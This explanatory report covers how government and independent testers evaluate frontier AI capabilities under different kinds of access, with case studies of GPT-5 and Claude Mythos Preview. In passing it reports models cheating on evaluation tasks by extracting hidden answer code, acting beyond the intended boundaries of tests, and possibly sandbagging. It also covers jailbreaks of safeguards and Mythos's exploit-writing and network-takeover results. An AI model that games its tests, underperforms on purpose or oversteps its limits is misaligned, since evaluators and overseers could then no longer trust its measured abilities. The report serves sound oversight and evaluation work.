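# How access to AI models shapes what governments know about their capabilities

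## Who can test an AI model, and what each kind of access shows

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell the use of them. Governments have to decide whether to buy those models, restrict them, prepare for them or leave them alone. Each choice depends on what a model can do, such as whether it can write working attack software or talk an amateur through growing a virus. Model evaluation tests for such capabilities by experiment. Britain and the United States each run a government body that evaluates models, and some nonprofits and small companies do too. How much any of them can learn depends largely on what the developer lets them use.

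Officials assessing a new model usually start with vendor claims, which are statements by the company that made it. Many of these appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. The developer has reasons to overstate some abilities and understate others. High scores attract customers and investors, while low scores on dangerous skills keep regulators away and make expensive precautions look unnecessary. One system card can do both by presenting a model as excellent at programming and unremarkable at hacking, although the two skills overlap a good deal.

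Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that developers can skew results in either direction. A developer can pick out its best runs, which makes the model look more capable than it usually is. It can also report only results obtained with safeguards on, meaning the training and filters intended to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The model then looks less dangerous than it will be once someone gets past them.

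Secrecy can also distort what outsiders know about AI development. In November 2026 the research nonprofit METR reported on 11 weeks of internal data from Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the risk report Anthropic had published in August understated how fast the company's development was speeding up. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. That may well be the whole explanation, but a reader who had only the August report could not have known about the discrepancy METR found.

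### The testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, is the British government body that tests advanced models. It has run evaluations since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 systems, covering hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous work and the strength of safeguards.

Its American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign models and works for American dominance of international standards,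 so it has a stake in the result when it compares American models with Chinese ones.

In autumn 2024, the UK and US AI safety institutes tested a model together before its release for the first time, when Anthropic gave them an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested OpenAI's o1 together that December. In July 2026, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

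Outside government, the best-known tester is METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), based in Berkeley, California. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment from developers, but they give it access to their models and free tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that companies charge for.

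Other groups specialise. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy organisation, lists SecureBio for biological risks, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) for network attacks, Apollo Research for covert and deceptive actions, and FAR.AI for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

### What each kind of access can answer

Someone who has only a developer's published documents can find weaknesses in its argument if the documents describe its method, but can't verify the numbers. In its first review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which METR later updated, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. One of METR's complaints was that a staff survey on use of the model provided little information about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

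**Public access** means use of a model by anyone, through an app, a paid programming interface or a download. The app and the interface show what a customer gets today, with the safeguards on. That may be all an agency needs to decide whether to buy the product. But the app and the interface are a poor guide to the most a model can do. Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards hide the model's full capabilities, and that rate limits may keep a tester from collecting enough runs. The evidence also arrives after the release, too late to affect it.

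A held-out benchmark is a test whose questions are kept private so that models cannot have trained on them. Running one through the developer's servers reveals the questions to the developer. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* cites guarantees against logging as one way to protect the institute's tests.

**Downloaded weights.** An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run, so testers don't need anyone's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks its early-2025 evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as done with no company involvement. A tester with the weights can also train the model further, remove its safeguards, inspect its internal calculations, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

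Charnock and colleagues report that examining the internals of open models has uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting alone missed. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted such full access on a closed model. Outsiders could therefore examine open models more thoroughly than closed ones, even though the closed models were more capable. Access to a model's weights does not reveal its training data, the filters around the developer's hosted product, or any stronger model the developer has kept back.

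**Pre-release access** is the simplest form of privileged access, which a developer gives only to chosen testers. It is the only way for outsiders to assess a new closed model while the developer can still delay its release or strengthen its safeguards. Its weakness is that testers get little time. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, SecureBio had eight days with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most such tests.

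The time available determines which tests are possible. UK AISI sorts its work into tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. Tests with tailored prompting and some expert probing take another week or two, and full expert probing or studies with human volunteers can take several weeks. Eight days is enough for the automated tier and perhaps a little more. Starting earlier gives testers more time, but the developer may then change the model more before releasing it to the public.

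**Access with safeguards reduced.** When a model refuses to help with an attack, the tester learns something about its safeguards but almost nothing about its skill. UK AISI therefore considers it essential to have a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training to refuse, alongside the version that the developer will release. OpenAI has let cybersecurity and biosafety testers use its models with and without such safeguards.

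A model's capabilities without safeguards are a reasonable estimate of what a determined user might eventually extract from the protected version released to the public. UK AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, though the work is getting harder. Of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other.

Testing a model with lowered safeguards measures its underlying capability but does not show how it ordinarily behaves. OpenAI (2026) made this point in August when it disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside testing partners. The incidents show that this kind of testing also carries risks.

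**Access to reasoning, logs and training details.** Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a tester who can read the raw version can often see why an attempt failed. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of the chain of thought from OpenAI's GPT-5 helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Testers can rarely verify such answers, so this evidence is still partly a vendor claim, though a more specific one than a press release.

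Inside access is also the only way to learn about a company's unreleased models. In early 2026 four developers gave METR their most capable internal models, and non-public information on how they used and monitored those models, for the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The speed-up that METR later measured at Anthropic came largely from unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so nobody testing the public Claude could have measured it.

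Such access comes with conditions, and they vary a good deal:

- For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says that it changed no conclusion as a result of OpenAI's review.
- In the four-company pilot, no developer could veto the public report. Any of them could have left silently along the way, however, and METR held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.
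- In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers roughly the access of its own risk staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company gave up its right to block their publications, apart from removing narrow categories of information such as customer data.
- OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

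All of this was voluntary. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits, developers decide in practice what access third parties get.

### How a capability test runs

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a new model could break into a small company's network. The model, the agency and its results are invented, but the procedure is roughly the one UK AISI uses.

The agency first defines the threat by asking who the attacker is and which steps the attacker would need help with. If the agency is worried about novices, the prompts should read like a novice's. UK AISI has found that a model's performance varies greatly between branches of hacking, so a poor result in one branch is weak evidence of how it would perform in the others.

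Testers next choose tasks to suit the capability. A set of questions may be enough to test knowledge. To test hacking, they mostly use agent tasks, in which software around the model lets it run commands, receive the results and try again. A capture-the-flag task is a hacking exercise in which the solver must find a hidden string in a target system, so a computer can check success. A cyber range is a simulated network for attacks that need many linked steps. Some tests need human participants. In one UK AISI experiment, non-experts with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

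A raw score means little without a human baseline. Specialists with doctorates score 38% on UK AISI's biology questions, so a model that gets half of them right has outscored the experts. For hacking tasks, the baseline is usually the time a professional would need. The invented agency might write ten tasks, five that take a professional an hour and five that take a full day.

Now the testers have to get the model to show its full ability. This work is called elicitation. It includes trying different prompts, supplying tools, sometimes training the model further, and setting a token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write during one attempt. Testers should do their tuning on separate practice tasks, because tuning on the test itself inflates the score. The agency then runs each task ten times, as UK AISI usually does, since the same model can fail on Monday and succeed on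 Tuesday. That makes 100 attempts in each setting. Here is how many succeed:

| | 2 million tokens per attempt | 50 million tokens per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public version, which refuses half the attempts | 20 | 35 |
| Safeguards off | 40 | 70 |

All four cells show results for the same model. An agency with public access and a modest budget would report a success rate of 20%. It might add that the model cannot do day-long tasks, because every success in the left-hand column came from the one-hour tasks. The longer attempts ran out of tokens before making progress.

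In real tests, the token budget sometimes has a larger effect than in the example. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's time horizon on hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. Tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One of the institute's cyber ranges would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

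More tokens do not always help. On a set of health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. Large budgets are not especially expensive. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10, though the total rises when testers run many tasks many times. Testers can overcome the limits in the left-hand column of the table by spending more money, but overcoming those in the top row requires the developer's consent or a jailbreak.

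A task that asks the model to find a hidden string is easy to score. For open-ended answers, testers write a marking guide and often have another model apply it, after checking its marks against those of human experts. They then report the uncertainty in the overall score. UK AISI reports the standard error *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the success rates across the *n* tasks. Suppose a model solves each of five short tasks 80% of the time and never solves any of five long ones, so its overall score is 40%. Then *s* is about 0.42 and the standard error is about 13 percentage points. With a hundred tasks split the same way, the standard error would be about 4 points.

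That figure covers only the uncertainty from the agency's choice of tasks. It leaves out the 30 points that the model lost to the token cap. Using a hundred tasks would have made the score more precise, but the cap would still have made it too low. A score therefore needs to come with its test conditions. UK AISI does this when it says that, in its setup and with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in its own collection.

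### Capability, propensity and the problem of absence

The invented test covers only capability, which is what a model can do when directed. Propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted. One model may be able to delete a company's records but never do so without an instruction, while another may be mediocre at hacking but often cut corners. For misuse by criminals, capability and safeguards matter most, because the criminal already intends harm. Propensity matters once people leave a model to work on its own.

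To find the limit of a capability, testers push the model as hard as they can, in conditions that no customer would see. Testers studying propensity, or what the model tends to do, need conditions close to normal use, and preferably records of what it has done in real work. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it concentrated on capability. It learned about some of the model's undesirable tendencies from incidents that OpenAI had recorded internally and chose to share.

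In practice, a model's propensities affect its capability scores. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks, such as by extracting hidden code that revealed the answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considers neither figure a robust measurement.

Even a success needs checking, but it is still much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into the test network and testers find no cheating in the logs, they know it can break into that network, even if it fails on later attempts. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may have refused the task, had too small a budget, been given a poor prompt, lacked a tool it needed, or held back on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. UK AISI has found that models can sometimes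 sandbag when told to, but by late 2025 it had seen no evidence of them doing so spontaneously.

Testers can miss a model's ability purely by chance. Suppose a model has a one in five chance of breaking into a given system on each independent attempt. A tester who runs ten attempts has about an 11% chance of seeing no successes (0.8 to the tenth power). An attacker who makes twenty attempts has a 99% chance of getting in at least once, and would spend $200 if each attempt cost $10.

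Better access removes some of the possible explanations for a model failing a test, but never all of them. If the safeguards are off, the failure is not a refusal, and if testers can read the chain of thought, deliberate underperformance becomes a less likely explanation. UK AISI says that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do, because it often cannot train them further, does not give them the largest possible budgets and does not always build special tools for them. It also considers the science too young for an outside test to certify that a system is safe.

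## GPT-5 in August 2025: judging progress from a public release

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, and put it into ChatGPT, where anyone could judge it. The company called the model "much smarter across the board" and cited record scores in mathematics, coding and health (Fortune, 2025). Many users were unimpressed. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) described customers mourning older models that some had treated as friends or therapists.

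Part of the trouble was how OpenAI delivered the model. ChatGPT now used a router, software that chose which model should answer a question based on how complex it looked. OpenAI had also removed the menu that let users pick a model themselves (Evans, 2025). The router broke on launch day. Sam Altman wrote that the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", and promised to make it clearer which model was answering (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some people who tried GPT-5 that day were probably not using its stronger version, and the app gave them little way to tell.

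Within weeks of GPT-5's release, *New Scientist*, the *New Yorker* and the *Financial Times* had all run articles suggesting that AI progress might be slowing. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, from the newsletter Obsolete, collects these articles and disputes them.

### What David Sacks argued

On Saturday 9 August David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote in a long post on X, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." By doomers he meant people who expected a rapid take-off to artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a superintelligence. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) gives the date of the post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the text.

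Sacks gave three observations against that prediction. The leading models had similar benchmark scores. Companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible if one of them were taking off. And models were specialising, in coding or mathematics for instance, instead of one model becoming best at everything. He called the resulting situation "Goldilocks", for these reasons:

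- Five major American companies were competing hard, which helped the country and kept power out of a single pair of hands. His own worst case was a merger of corporate and state power.
- Open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. China had committed itself to them, and he wanted more American companies to do the same.
- Specialised applications would do much of the useful work, leaving room for start-ups.
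- People still had to set the goals, supply the context and check the output, so he considered predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

He added that the race was dynamic and "this could change", and he praised strong improvements in quality and price. He never mentions GPT-5 by name or says that progress has stopped, so the post is milder than the slowdown story that formed around it.

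Sacks was right that the race was close. The forecaster Wildeford pointed out in *GPT-5* that the new model scored about the same as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on a set of PhD-level science questions, and failed to beat Grok 4 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. But these results didn't show whether AI progress was slowing down, because companies can be level with each other at any speed. That required comparing GPT-5 with models from previous years on a common scale.

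### METR's measurement

METR had done that before the launch, using the access to GPT-5's reasoning and the answers from OpenAI described in the previous section. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists 6 August as the day METR added GPT-5, three days before Sacks posted. The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a financial simulation run 30 times faster takes about eight hours.

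The researchers then paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. They recorded more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, though the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks. Each model tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail.

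The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. The fitting procedure finds *h* and *β* for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

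METR also gives GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes. The two horizons determine the curve, with *β* at about 0.83. On this curve, GPT-5 would succeed on about 90% of attempts at ten-minute tasks, 67% at one-hour tasks and 26% at eight-hour tasks. These are averages, and results varied widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

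A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works alone. The model usually finishes much faster. The human times also come from people who don't have long experience with the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested the method on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task at GPT-5's horizon might therefore take someone who knows the project 8 to 27 minutes.

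Measured by horizon, progress did not slow with GPT-5. Kwa and colleagues had found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The research group Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5's horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, while GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's, and that both jumps fit the long-term trend. The jump to GPT-5 was smaller but took 29 months rather than 34, so the horizon doubled every 6.2 months, compared with every 6.6 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

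METR's time-horizon estimate for any one model is rough. Its 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes, which includes its estimates for Grok 4 (109 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.1 (114 minutes), so the time horizons also support Sacks's point about clustering. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the estimates in the same direction.

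In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the measurement with 228 tasks, including more than twice as many long ones as before. GPT-5's estimate rose to 214 minutes and GPT-4's fell, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new suite has its own weakness, since people had been timed on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

### Why GPT-5 felt like a small step

The same curve helps explain the disappointment. The table uses METR's original horizons for three OpenAI models (5.4, 94 and 137 minutes), with the simplifying assumption that all three have GPT-5's slope.

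| | Predicted success, 5-minute task | Predicted success, 4-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 52% | 4% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 94% | 39% |

OpenAI and its rivals released so many models in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 that almost nobody went straight from one to the other. Anyone who did would have found GPT-5 a different kind of tool. But people compared it with whatever they had used the week before, and those who already used o3 for five-minute jobs would hardly have noticed a difference.

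Older benchmarks, like easy requests, leave little room for newer models to show improvement. Obsolete asked the *New Scientist* writer which tests showed a slowdown, and he named MMLU, a general knowledge quiz. Scores on it rose from 44% with GPT-3 to 86% with GPT-4, which left at most 14 points to gain, and GPT-5 added only a few. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder set of real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%.

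The name also raised expectations. Evans thought the model continued the steady improvement of the previous two or three years, and blamed the backlash on the number 5 and on Altman's talk of superintelligence. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* explains that earlier whole-number versions had been much larger models, trained with far more computing power. GPT-5 was not significantly bigger, so people who expected the results of a big scale-up got a refinement instead.

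### The models nobody outside could try

Even a perfect test of GPT-5 would have measured only what OpenAI had chosen to release. On 19 July 2025, less than three weeks before the launch, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. Wei and Altman said the company would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months.

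So when Sacks wrote his post, OpenAI had an internal model that was better at math than GPT-5. The public knew about it only because OpenAI had announced it.

The gap remained in October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by another unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that three had a sign error. Mathematicians could check the proofs, so the manuscripts are good evidence of what the model can do. But without access to the model, they could not try it on problems they chose or find out where it fails.

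The Indian Express reports that METR, in its investigation at Anthropic that autumn, found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the scores of the public models alone could also be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace. Including the internal models rules out that reading.

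This evidence also has limits. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's caution that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade.

### Chips and state laws

The case for restricting chip sales to China depends partly on how soon decisive AI systems will arrive. If they are two years away, the chips that China cannot buy today could determine who builds them first. But if they take ten years, today's chips will be obsolete by then, and restrictions may mainly encourage China to build its own chip industry. An official who believes AI progress is slowing therefore has a reason to allow sales.

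Some people in and around the administration did connect the two. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, wrote after the launch that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". That August, thezvi's *AI #131 Part 2* listed him as making the counterargument in the debate over chip controls. A think-tank researcher told the *Financial Times* that the administration's effort to spread American AI abroad probably reflected a different belief about the chance of a sudden take-off.

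It is much less clear whether the belief influenced any decision. In August President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China, including Nvidia's H20, in return for 15% of the revenue. Obsolete treats the H20 decision as a consequence of the slowdown story, but its evidence is that the decision came shortly after Sacks's post, which does not discuss chip exports. Transformer relays a report that the White House's technology policy staff had not vetted the revenue-sharing proposal, which suggests that arguments about AGI were not central to it.

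The link to federal preemption, a national law that would override state AI laws, is weaker still. Trump had already called for it when he announced his AI Action Plan in July, before GPT-5 came out, and Sacks did not mention state laws in his post. Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, discussed preemption in August as a bargain with AI companies, and thought it would be "complete insanity" to give them preemption and a liability shield merely for publishing some safety documents. His argument does not depend on how fast AI is improving.

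### Later models, and the case for Sacks

The expected slowdown did not happen. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-5's time horizon at 3 hours on METR's revised scale, compared with 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. By May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

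Sacks's observation about leapfrogging held up better. Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was only two months old. His confidence that self-improvement could be ruled out has held up poorly. METR now attributes most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI doing research and development, although mainly by assisting human researchers.

Sacks was arguing against a particular scenario, and in August 2025 the evidence did count against its fastest versions. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), an essay by someone who took short timelines seriously, also concluded that progress that year had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but that a large increase in training had not produced a very large jump, such as a horizon of eight hours. METR, which had far better access than Sacks needed for his post, likewise judged that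 further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to let them automate AI research or survive on their own outside human control. Sacks's mistake was to treat a reasonable judgement about the next few months as a conclusion about AGI.

A second defence is that the time horizon exaggerates practical progress. METR found in a trial that experienced programmers took 19% longer to do their work when they used early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools were speeding them up. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of human testers is small and biased. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low standard for anyone who needs reliable software.

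*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. About half of the doublings in time horizon between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fell in that range, so the 25-fold jump overstates how much the models improved. This does not affect the growth since GPT-5, which lies in the range where longer tasks are harder for models.

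The best evidence on the sceptical side came late, from data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's use of AI. Naam analysed this data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam could not run the same check on Anthropic, which had not published comparably detailed data.

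## Claude Mythos Preview: official tests of a model the public could not use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it to only about 50 organisations, because it considered the model too good at breaking into software to put on general sale. Almost nobody could try it and form an opinion of it, whereas GPT-5 had been open to anyone. Many of the officials who had to respond to the news could not use the model either.

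### What Anthropic claimed

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code that uses it, for instance to crash a machine or take it over. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developer doesn't yet know about. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

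*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff used the model to search for software vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability, and let it experiment. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, they assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain a flaw. A final copy then assessed whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

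The oldest bug was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The thousand runs that found this bug and several dozen others cost less than $20,000 in total. Automated testing tools had missed a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg in five million passes, although Carlini and colleagues did not rate it as critical.

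The bigger change was in exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when researchers repeated the experiment. In another test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched targets, which Opus 4.6 had never managed.

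Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon, and wanted the people who maintain critical software to fix its flaws first. It set up a programme for this called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn a flaw into a complete attack.

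Outsiders could check very little of this. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some of them, Anthropic published a hash, a short string computed from a document. Anyone can use it later to confirm that the document has not changed. A hash can prove that Anthropic held a particular report in April, but it could not help a bank or a ministry decide that month whether to believe the total.

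The best support for the total came from contractors Anthropic hired, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But Anthropic sent the most severe bugs to reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical of the thousands nobody had reviewed.

### A real jump, or marketing?

Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is*, a hostile newsletter essay, collects reactions from sceptics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the risk "overblown" and felt that "we were played". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the announcement as "BS from self-delusion" and said that smaller models could already do the same things. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that Anthropic had used vague language and left out the metrics needed to verify its claims. David Sacks, who had left his White House post in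 March, accused the company of a history of "scare tactics".

The essay adds that Anthropic had a motive, because it was planning to sell shares by the end of the year and its coding product had been getting bad press. The security expert Bruce Schneier also called the affair a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Others suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model to everyone.

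These are good reasons to discount a vendor claim, but a company with a commercial motive can also have a dangerous model. LeCun's point was more useful because someone could test it. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). That weakens Anthropic's case somewhat, though recognising a flaw is easier than being the first to find it in a large program.

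On the other side, the think tank IAPS told policymakers in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* to treat the model, and the trend behind it, as a national security risk that required urgent action. It cited both Anthropic's assessments and independent ones. Some people who took the danger seriously were less sure how big the jump was. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was roughly what a larger model should have been able to do by then, but that it had crossed a threshold at which hacking ability became "quite scary". The podcast host Rob Wiblin had made an explainer video about the model days after the announcement. He later put the chance that its hacking abilities had been overstated at 50/50, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

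Marcus's post on the announcement, *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a complaint that outsiders could not evaluate the model and did not know what part humans had played in its discoveries. UK AISI could help address the lack of outside evaluation.

### What UK AISI found

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release and published its results within about a week of the announcement. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges.

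The institute sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels. On the hardest, expert level, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time with a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reads the other scores off UK AISI's charts as about 93% on the next level down, 85% on the one below that and 95% on the easiest. The score probably dips to 85% because the two easiest levels allowed only 2.5 million tokens. On those levels, Mythos Preview was about as good as several models already on sale.

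The ranges separated Mythos Preview from other models more clearly. In "The Last Ones", testers place a model on a simulated company network and tell it to take full control of it. The attack requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and UK AISI estimates that it would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, using up to 100 million tokens in each, and no earlier model had completed it. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

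Mythos Preview failed on the second range, "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the industrial equipment, so UK AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

Anthropic could not have supplied the same comparison from its own tests. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had mostly saturated the benchmarks they used to track progress, scoring too near the top for them to measure further improvement. They turned to finding new vulnerabilities instead, and compared the results with earlier ones from other Claude models. UK AISI has tracked hacking ability since 2023, adding harder tests as models improved. Its chart for the easier capture-the-flag tasks starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from November 2022, and includes models from both OpenAI and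 Anthropic.

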